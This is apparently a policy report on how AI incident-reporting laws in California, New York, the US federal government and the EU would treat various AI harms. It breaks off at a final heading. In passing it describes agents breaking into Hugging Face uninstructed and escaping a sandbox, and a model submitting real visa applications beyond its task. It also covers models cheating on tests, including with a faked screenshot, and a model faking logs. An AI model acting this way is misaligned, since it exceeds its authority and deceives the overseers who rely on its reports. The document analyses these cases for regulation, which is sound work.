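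A law that includes near misses has to define the outcome that was narrowly avoided. If the law covers deaths, the Hugging Face break-in was a near miss. If it covers agents escaping control, the break-in was a full incident, and a near miss would be something like an agent that found a hole in the sandbox but was caught before using it. The second definition would produce far more reports.

### Whether the older bills would have covered Hugging Face

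Senator Scott Wiener says that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. That bill required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours. The term meant an incident that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

- a model acts autonomously in a way that no user requested;
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights escape;
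- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses a model without authorisation to cause or enable critical harm.

New York's original RAISE Act used almost the same four categories. Two of them cover what happened in July, because the agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions and the sandbox failed to contain them. Neither bill required injury or deception for an event to count.

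Both bills required a link to critical harm, which in SB 1047 meant disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bills worded this link slightly differently, and SB 1047 required the incident to increase the risk of critical harm. The better reading is that the break-in did so while hundreds of agents were loose with stolen passwords. OpenAI could have argued that the risk was lower afterwards than before, because the break-in ended within days and led the company to tighten its security, but by that reasoning no contained incident would ever count.

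New York's original wording is easier to satisfy. It required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", and an event can be evidence of a danger without increasing it. OpenAI's own statements would have made such evidence hard to dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that by late August the company had said its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, and had paused some internal work on it.

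Wiener is probably right, although a determined lawyer could have contested it. If the 72 hours had started on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 19 July, two days before it told the public. But both bills still required the developer to judge the level of risk before reporting, so they would have reduced, but not removed, the problem Arnold and Llerena describe.

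### What OpenAI and California now want

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026 it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect models with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It would define these incidents as model behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

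The word "could" is a concession, because it removes the need for any injury. The definition is otherwise narrow and closely follows the July break-in. It would not cover a model that deceived its developer without touching anyone else's systems, or the theft of a model's weights. The duty to monitor may be the more valuable part of the proposal, because reporting deadlines start only when a company notices an incident.

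Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It told the Government Operations Agency to advise by 16 November on several changes to state law. One would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. The order itself did not change any reporting duty. Its wording is based on known cases, so a definition that followed it too closely could miss new kinds of incident.

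The recommendations came out on 18 November. They include expanded incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of development, and a state power to order a model's emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Only the legislature can amend SB 53. Kuang wrote in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session, which Newsom had suggested. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

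### The federal definition

The widest current definition is federal and voluntary. It comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. In a "control incident", an agent's uninstructed actions compromise its operator's safeguards, and this includes breaches of limits that the operator never spelled out. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a hacker tricks an agent with a hidden instruction, the agencies do not treat the agent's behaviour as the primary cause of a control incident.

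This definition avoids most of the difficulties with the deception category, because a company does not have to decide what its model intended or whether the risk of catastrophe rose. It also covers acts other than hacking, and the agencies give unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery as examples.

Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and the model compromised no government system. California has no category for this, but it looks like a control incident.

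The table applies four definitions to five events. Apart from California's decision on Hugging Face, no authority has ruled on any of these combinations.

| Event | California law now | New York's original bill | OpenAI's proposal | Federal control incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to the emergency office | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals copy a model's weights, nobody hurt | No | Very likely | No | No, because humans did it |
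| Model fakes its logs inside the developer's offices | Arguable | Probably | No | Yes |
| 20 visa applications on a live website | No | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| Hiring tool marks down career breaks | No | No | No | No |

The federal definition covers only what agents do, so it leaves out the theft of model weights. A law that adopted it would need a separate category for theft.

Notifying the government is one of the ten federal practices, all of which are voluntary. But the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has called disclosure a national security obligation, though it named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Emil Michael, the defence official designing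 the process, has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. That threat may well persuade companies to report, but it does not tell them which events count. On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord they had agreed in September, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding.

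By early December 2026, none of these moves had changed a legal duty to report. The federal process could still do so indirectly, because the California Legislature let the state accept equivalent federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules. If California accepted a finished version of that process, the wider definition would bind any developer that chose to follow the federal process. Britain has no compulsory reporting scheme, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

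### Too many reports, and other objections

A broad reporting requirement could bring an agency more reports than it can review. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a research group, that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model told to update a web application instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If every such episode counted as a reportable near miss, a large developer might have thousands a month, and the few that mattered would be hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, asks in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* for timely notice of "actionable information" to the right recipients, a standard most faked screenshots would not meet.

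Arnold and Llerena reply that most reports could take less work and arrive later, because only the most severe events need an immediate response from the police or other authorities. For many other events, a developer could send a simple notice first and a full account after it had dealt with the problem, or only if officials asked for one. Companies could report minor events in periodic batches. In California, they could use the quarterly summaries of risk assessments that large developers already send the state. A quarterly summary would be far too slow to warn a company that still has an agent inside its systems, but the federal practices treat telling affected parties as a separate step from notifying the government.

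Reporting duties may also discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that watches its agents closely will find more near misses than a careless rival, and will look worse for reporting them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only to what a risk assessment uncovers, the easiest way to avoid reporting is to do a poor assessment. They suggest minimum standards for assessments, and anonymous or combined reports so that a company does not suffer for finding its own faults. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would also help, because it would set a minimum for how closely a company must look.

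Candid reports also create legal and security risks. To address the legal risk, GovAI proposes a safe harbour, a promise that authorities will not use a prompt and honest report against the company that files it. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the White House task force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This would not stop private lawsuits or actions by state attorneys general. A safe harbour can also be too generous if it lets a company escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it first. American aviation has a workable compromise. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration then waives penalties for many accidental violations, but not for deliberate ones or crimes.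 Wei and Heim consider whether AI incident reports should go to a regulator or to a body without such powers one of the main questions in designing a reporting system.

The security risk is harder to remove. A report that explains how a model escaped is useful to anyone who wants to help another one escape, and an office that holds many such reports is an obvious target for spies. The states exempt reports from public-records laws, but this doesn't protect them from hackers. A short first notice carries less risk, because the developer can leave out the technical details until it has fixed the flaw.

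The last objection is about competition. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who thinks OpenAI's request could protect its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI says that its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and smaller companies may not be able to absorb such costs. The objection is fair when applied to compulsory monitoring and security, but it is much weaker against reporting, because a short form takes almost no work to fill in and the state laws apply only to developers that can afford to train a frontier model.

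These objections count heavily against requiring companies to report every near miss, but not against requiring them to report a short list of events. Few companies have frontier model weights to steal, for example, so a rule that made every theft reportable would produce too few reports to overwhelm anyone. Companies could report minor near misses in periodic summaries or through a voluntary channel.

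### Risks to rights before anyone breaks the law

None of these proposals adds harm to people's rights as a ground for reporting. OpenAI's definition covers third parties' confidential information, but only when a model gets past their security. Newsom's order mentions civil rights in its preamble, when discussing the state's own AI purchases, but its item on reporting covers only loss of control. The federal definition might catch some threats to rights by accident. For example, a model that sends the police a false tip has exceeded its task, and the tip could lead to a wrongful arrest. But a hiring tool that marks applicants down for career breaks stays within its task, however many people it wrongly rejects. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for extending reporting to open models and agent tools, which would widen the range of developers and products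 covered.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act is already the closest equivalent of a near-miss rule for rights, and it is separate from the duty to report serious incidents. It concerns AI systems that "present a risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The test comes from product-safety law, under which a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. A system can meet this test even if nobody has been harmed and no right has been infringed.

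Under Article 20, a provider that becomes aware of such a risk in its high-risk system must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. Article 26 applies to deployers, such as an employer using a hiring tool. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create such a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay.

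Suppose the maker of the invented hiring tool had tested its update the day after release, before any employer had relied on the new scores, and found that it marked down career breaks. Article 73 would not apply, because the tool had not yet breached anyone's rights. The company would still have to inform the authority under Article 20, because the tool could disadvantage thousands of women. Article 20 also covers tools that present a risk while working exactly as designed, such as one built to prefer unbroken careers. The definition of a serious incident leaves a gap here because it requires an "incident or malfunctioning".

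Article 79 does not exactly cover near misses, because it describes a dangerous product rather than an event. If engineers caught the same fault before releasing the update, there would be no dangerous product on the market and probably nothing to report, even though other companies might learn from the mistake. The Act also has no such rule for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, but they have to report only serious incidents.

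The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 20 and 26 of the Act, but not Article 79. Authorities can therefore already examine a system they believe threatens people's rights, but its maker does not yet have a duty under Article 20 to tell them about it.

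## Discrimination, chatbot and sexual-image cases tested against the definitions

The hiring tool that marks down career breaks is hypothetical, but a lawsuit in San Francisco makes similar allegations about real software. In two other well-documented cases, a teenager killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and users of the social network X made sexual images of real people with the chatbot Grok. None of the three cases involves an escape or a break-in, and the state laws' definition probably covers none of them. The European definition fits them better, but any duty to report depends on who made the system, what it is for and when it went on sale.

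### Workday's hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, took the software company Workday to court in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports his claim that employers with the company's screening software turned him down every time, though he sought over 100 positions. Some rejections, including his, allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs argue that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people, partly because Workday trains them on employers' existing staff. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

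Judge Rita Lin has not decided whether the tools discriminate. She rejected the claim that Workday intended them to discriminate, but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than others. In June 2026 she also allowed a claim that the software screens people out based on signs of illness, such as medical leave, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* mentions gaps in employment history as another such sign, which makes the real case similar to the invented one.

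Even if all the plaintiffs' allegations are true, the state laws would not require a report, because they do not cover discrimination and nothing suggests that Workday trains models large enough to make it a frontier developer.

Europe lists software that filters job applications as a high-risk use, so Workday, as the provider, would have to report incidents. The company describes itself in court as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). That argument would not help it much under Article 73, which also covers indirect harm. Workday would benefit more from the postponed starting dates and the exemption for tools already on sale.

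A company can report only what it knows, and the lawsuit has shown how scattered that knowledge is. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests or its customers' data on applicants. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman et al.) explains that lawyer-client privilege protects the tests because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday does not control the applicant data because its contract gives ownership to the employers. Yet some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

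These rulings apply to lawsuits, and a European regulator could demand documents that a plaintiff cannot get. But one of Beeler's grounds was that Workday had not submitted the test data to a regulator. That gives companies a reason to be wary of regulators, because sharing bias tests with a government may make it harder to keep them from people who sue. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of the testing.

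### Why no single rejection looks like an incident

An invented example shows why discrimination is hard to report as an event. A hiring tool screens 5,000 men and 5,000 women and passes 1,500 of the men (30%) and 1,000 of the women (20%) on to employers. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.67. A long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

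If women had passed at the men's rate, the tool would have let through another 500 of the 4,000 women it rejected, but nobody can say which 500. All 4,000 received the same message as the 3,500 rejected men. Applicants may not know that software scored them. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It adds that the applicants' statements describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

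The employers may not notice either. If the 10,000 applications went to 200 employers, each would receive about 50. The table shows the average result, assuming 100 applications arrive each day.

| Results examined | Men who pass | Women who pass | Could luck explain the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One employer, 50 applicants | 7 or 8 of 25 | 5 of 25 | Easily |
| All employers, first 3 days | 45 of 150 | 30 of 150 | Possibly |
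| All employers, first 10 days | 150 of 500 | 100 of 500 | Hardly |
| All employers, 100 days | 1,500 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | No |

By chance, women would do at least as well as men at about a quarter of the employers. An employer could check its own figures and conclude in good faith that the tool was fair. To see the problem, someone would have to combine results from many employers and know each applicant's sex. Detecting bias by ethnicity or disability is harder because European data protection law restricts the collection of such information, though the AI Act lets companies use it for this purpose under strict conditions.

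Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. In this example, the 15 days could start on the tenth day, when the combined figures would have worried a statistician, or months later, when somebody did the calculation. The article refers to when the provider becomes aware, not when it should have become aware. Read literally, it means the 15 days do not start for a provider that never compares the two groups.

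The Act partly deals with this in Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. A provider that ignored that duty would have a weak defence if it claimed not to have known the ratio. But a provider that knows the ratio may still not know whether anyone has broken the law. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains that in the United States an employer can answer a disparate-impact claim by showing that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Applicants can still win if the employer refused a workable alternative that did less harm. European law allows a similar defence. A provider could therefore know about the 0.67 ratio for months and maintain, perhaps sincerely, that it had no infringement to report.

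### A death after conversations with a chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that no one had intervened. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

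SB 53 was not yet in force when he died. Could any of its categories cover a similar death in California now?

The stolen-weights category clearly could not cover a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide. The deception category could not either, since a chatbot that encourages a user to keep secrets from his parents is not deceiving its developer. One death is far too few for a catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that even 60 suicides over a year were 60 separate incidents. The conduct is also not clearly on the acts' list of crimes, which includes murder, because California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime.

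The remaining category is loss of control, which requires only one death. The best argument for applying it is that the model was behaving in a way OpenAI had tried to prevent. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The model's training no longer produced the behaviour OpenAI wanted, which on a broad reading is a loss of control even though nobody had stolen or tampered with the model.

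The narrow reading is more convincing. OpenAI could have changed the model or closed the account at any moment, so it still had control in the usual sense. The broad reading would also make almost any wrong answer reportable if it injured someone. A legislature that wanted that result could more simply have listed deaths and injuries from a model's output. Even on the broad reading, the loss of control must have caused the death, which a developer would contest in almost every suicide.

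The duty would not apply to some companies anyway. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a companion service. The service's maker is not known to have trained models above the computing threshold. OpenAI trains such models, but it has not published how much computing it used for GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot be sure that GPT-4o was above the threshold.

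European law handles the death much better. Suppose a boy in Lyon died after similar conversations with ChatGPT. His death would be a serious incident even if the link to ChatGPT was indirect. OpenAI could object that he had misused the product, but a suicidal user is easy to foresee. Article 73 would not apply because general conversation is not a listed high-risk use, but OpenAI would have to report the death under the separate duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission's template would give it 10 days to tell the AI Office.

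This route fails when one company makes the model and another makes the chatbot. A small firm that runs a companion app on another company's model usually supplies neither a high-risk system nor a model with systemic risk, so neither reporting duty applies to it. The model's maker has a duty to report but may never hear about the death.

Here too, the company and the family each know only part of what happened. The chatbot company has the conversations but normally cannot tell that a user has died. It can count alarming messages, but most people who write them do not die. The family knows about the death but may never open the chat history. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations when they looked through his phone.

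### Grok's sexual images

In late December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a feature that let users of X alter photographs by asking Grok. Users quickly found that Grok would undress the people in them. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) gives about 3 million images in less than two weeks. At least 23,000 were child sexual abuse images, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

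SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, while this was happening. xAI almost certainly counts as a frontier developer, and it must have known about the images, because they were appearing publicly on a sister service. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk first responded by laughing at some of them. The law still did not require a report, because the images caused no bodily injury of the kind it requires. Grok also did openly what its users asked, so it neither escaped control nor deceived xAI.

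The episode fits the part of the European definition that covers rights. A sexualised picture of an identifiable woman is personal data, and making one without her consent would very probably breach the GDPR. Millions of pictures should satisfy the Commission's large-scale test. An illness that kept a girl out of school might also meet the Commission's standard for serious harm to health. Making pictures is not a listed high-risk use, so any duty would fall on xAI as the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

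xAI could raise two objections. If a separate image model produced the pictures, that model might be too small to carry the duty. The company could also say that there was no "incident or malfunctioning" because Grok worked as intended. Oregon and Virginia, which sued xAI's owner, SpaceX, in November 2026, allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. If they are right, a deliberate choice could give xAI a better argument against reporting than an accident would have done.

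The EU has since made the breach easier to prove. On 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the operator of a small "nudification" website still has no incident to report, because its product is banned rather than classed as high-risk and it does not supply a large model. This gap matters little, since a business that ignores the ban is unlikely to report incidents. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

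### Other duties that collect these harms

Colorado came closest to creating an American duty to report AI discrimination. According to Lowenstein Sandler's summary, its 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to disclose known risks of discrimination to the attorney general and the businesses using the systems within 90 days of discovery. The 90 days could start when one of those businesses made a credible report or when the developer's own tests showed that the system had probably discriminated. A business that discovered discrimination by a system it used also had to tell the attorney general. These rules suit harms that emerge slowly from statistics, because they give companies time to investigate and do not require a single event. If Workday's own tests had shown bias, the company would have found it hard to avoid disclosing it under such rules.

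The duty never took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that Colorado repealed the act before its start date of 30 June 2026, after critics said it would stifle innovation. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that the new law drops both the reports to the attorney general and the duty to take care to avoid discrimination. It requires businesses to notify people when an automated tool helps make an important decision about them, and to keep records for three years. The attorney general will therefore be able to investigate a complaint, but nobody has to alert the office to a problem. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but xAI's court challenge may delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

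From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to ZwillGen, the report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services and describe how the operator responds to suicidal thoughts and keeps the chatbot from encouraging them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the report contains no personal information about users. The office will publish data from it online.

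The operator does not have to report deaths. If Adam Raine had died in 2027, the report might have reflected his case only as one or more referrals in the yearly total. The total will also be hard to interpret, since a high number could mean that many users are in danger or that the company is good at noticing them. It is still useful because regulators could follow one company's figures over time and question a large service that reported almost no referrals. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the law applies, with several exemptions, to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT can do both, but OpenAI could argue that people mostly use it for other things.

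A much older federal law covers part of the Grok case. It requires American online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. The law does not cover sexual images of adults or oblige services to look for illegal images. Reports concern individual pictures and accounts, so 23,000 of them would not necessarily show that one software feature had produced all the images.

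The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, which should have drawn attention to that feature. X has published three such reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok, although one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The inquiry was still open in early December.

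### Whether other laws fill the gap

Critics of SB 53 say it falls short however well California enforces it. Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters reported their objection that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out AI's capacity to spread disinformation, damage the environment and perpetuate sexism and racism. They also object that the law does not cover systems that governments use to profile or score people, which can lead to accusations of fraud or the loss of benefits.

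Defenders of a narrow law can reply that one statute need not cover everything. California passed more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) describes states considering separate bills on frontier models, companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions, and discrimination was already illegal long before AI. A single law covering all these subjects would probably be longer and vaguer, and it would send reports about hiring to an office that handles emergency planning.

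The reply is strongest for Grok. Oregon, Virginia and three teenagers in Tennessee have sued, the Commission is investigating, and SpaceX told investors that Grok-related legal risks exceed €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). A report to California in January would have given officials little information that they could not see on X. It might have revealed facts that were not public, such as the size of Grok's safety team, which reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. But the authorities' main difficulty has been getting the company to act. Dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still on Grok's website in June.

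For chatbots, the reply is partly right. SB 243 lets people sue operators whose violations injure them, and its yearly reports will give the state some figures. But the state won't learn from those figures that a particular model has begun to handle suicidal users badly after an update. A frontier developer that noticed such a change in March could wait until its next yearly report, and would then have to give only a total and a description of its procedures.

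The reply also doesn't resolve the criticism about state scoring. California agencies already have to tell the state's technology department each year which high-risk automated systems they use. They only have to list the systems, not report harm, yet their 2025 reports were still incomplete. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) found that they reported no systems that year and six in 2026, including some they had failed to report the year before.

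In hiring, other laws prohibit discrimination but do little to reveal it. New York City requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools that compares how often different groups pass, and it fines employers up to $1,500 a day for breaking its rules on these tools. Publishing the pass rates avoids having to decide when an incident occurred. But *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, but this helps only applicants who already suspect discrimination. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so much of the enforcement now depends on private lawsuits.

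The leading discrimination case is Mobley v. Workday. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024. On 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley filed his complaint, Judge Lin will hear arguments about whether the applicants can sue as a group. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

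## What incident databases show about AI harms

Researchers and volunteers were collecting AI incidents from the news years before any American state required AI companies to report them. Their databases are the best public evidence of how AI harms people, so they give a rough idea of what each legal definition would cover. However, their incident counts give equal weight to events of very different scale. In one database, a lawsuit alleging that hiring software secretly scored applicants for many employers counts as one incident, and so does a fake nude picture that a Texas student posted of a classmate.

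### How the collections work

Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event and an alleged harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This causal test resembles the "but for" test in the European Commission's draft guidance, but the database's threshold for harm is much lower. A court filing that somebody later corrected can qualify, as can an unjustified account suspension. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. It usually doesn't count if the robot shuts itself down.

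Each database entry covers one event, and editors add later stories, lawsuits and fines to the original entry. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and add a summary, a type of harm and a severity rating. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a case that returns to the news as a lawsuit may count twice.

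The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sorts entries automatically and applies its labels broadly. In mid-November 2026, it classified a failed voice-cloning scam in Greece as an incident, although the couple targeted lost no money, and did the same with a Microsoft outage that the company denied was caused by AI. It classified a start-up's failure to pay its staff as a hazard because the company builds military robots.

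The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository takes public submissions and filters them, as the AI Incident Database does. The fourth collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's cases by kind of risk and to rate ten types of harm, but gathers no cases of its own. Simon Mylius, who helped build the tracker, told TIME in January 2026 that the database's lack of structure made trends "very, very difficult" to see.

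| Collection | Who adds a case | What counts as one entry | Latest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | The public submits, editors decide | An event, with all later reports about it | About 1,600 incidents |
| OECD AIM | Language models, from a news feed | A cluster of news stories | About 19,000 incidents and hazards |
| AIAAIC | The public submits, editors decide | An incident or controversy | Probably more than 1,000 that the AI Incident Database lacks |
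| MIT tracker | Nobody; it reclassifies the AI Incident Database | The same events | 1,600 incidents |

The tracker's total comes from MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The OECD's total includes hazards as well as incidents, so it is less alarming than it looks. In spring 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. If the proportions have stayed the same, the monitor now has about 12,000 incidents.

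The AIAAIC figure is inferred from the largest attempt to combine the three databases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened out hazards, merged duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor. Some duplicates probably remain, because the researchers' software kept records separate when it could not determine whether they described the same event.

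### Which kinds of harm appear most often

Deliberate misuse of AI accounts for the largest share of the 1,498 incidents in the tracker's classification as of 10 June 2026 (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*).

| Kind of risk | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
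| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

The combined collection has a similar pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues put 43% of their 9,001 incidents under malicious use and 13% under system safety and failures. They used the same categories as the tracker. One language model coded every incident, and a second checked a tenth of them. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement between coders, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The first model's kappa against a human coder was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents. The two models' agreement on the kind of risk was 0.88 to 0.90.

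These categories are too broad to show how often some specific harms occur. Allmendinger and colleagues' coding rules put voice-cloning fraud and sexual deepfakes of real people in the same subcategory of malicious use, and propaganda and cyberattacks elsewhere in that category. System safety covers both an AI system that pursues its own goals against its operators' wishes and a robot that drops a box. The published totals combine these two kinds of incident, so readers can't tell from them how many involve loss of control.

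*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. Scams and impersonation made up 18%, political and civic influence operations 17%, and sexual images 8%. Robotaxis, robots and other machines in the physical world made up 12%, though some of those incidents hurt no one. AI agents and cybersecurity made up 7%, and only some of those incidents involved an agent exceeding its instructions.

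The choice of database also affects who appears as a victim. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which a child was plausibly harmed or faced a credible risk of harm. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor is roughly ten times the size of the AI Incident Database but supplied 24 times as many of these cases. Someone using only the AI Incident Database could easily conclude that AI rarely affects children.

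Making deepfake videos is the most common primary purpose of the AI systems in incidents recorded by the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) except Alphabet, Google's owner. The mix of incidents in their data changes sharply when a company must be identifiable. Only 1,901 of their incidents involved an SEC-registered company with filings before and after the event. Malicious use accounts for 8% of that subset, compared with 43% of the full set, while system safety accounts for 30%, compared with 13%.

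### How severe the recorded harm is

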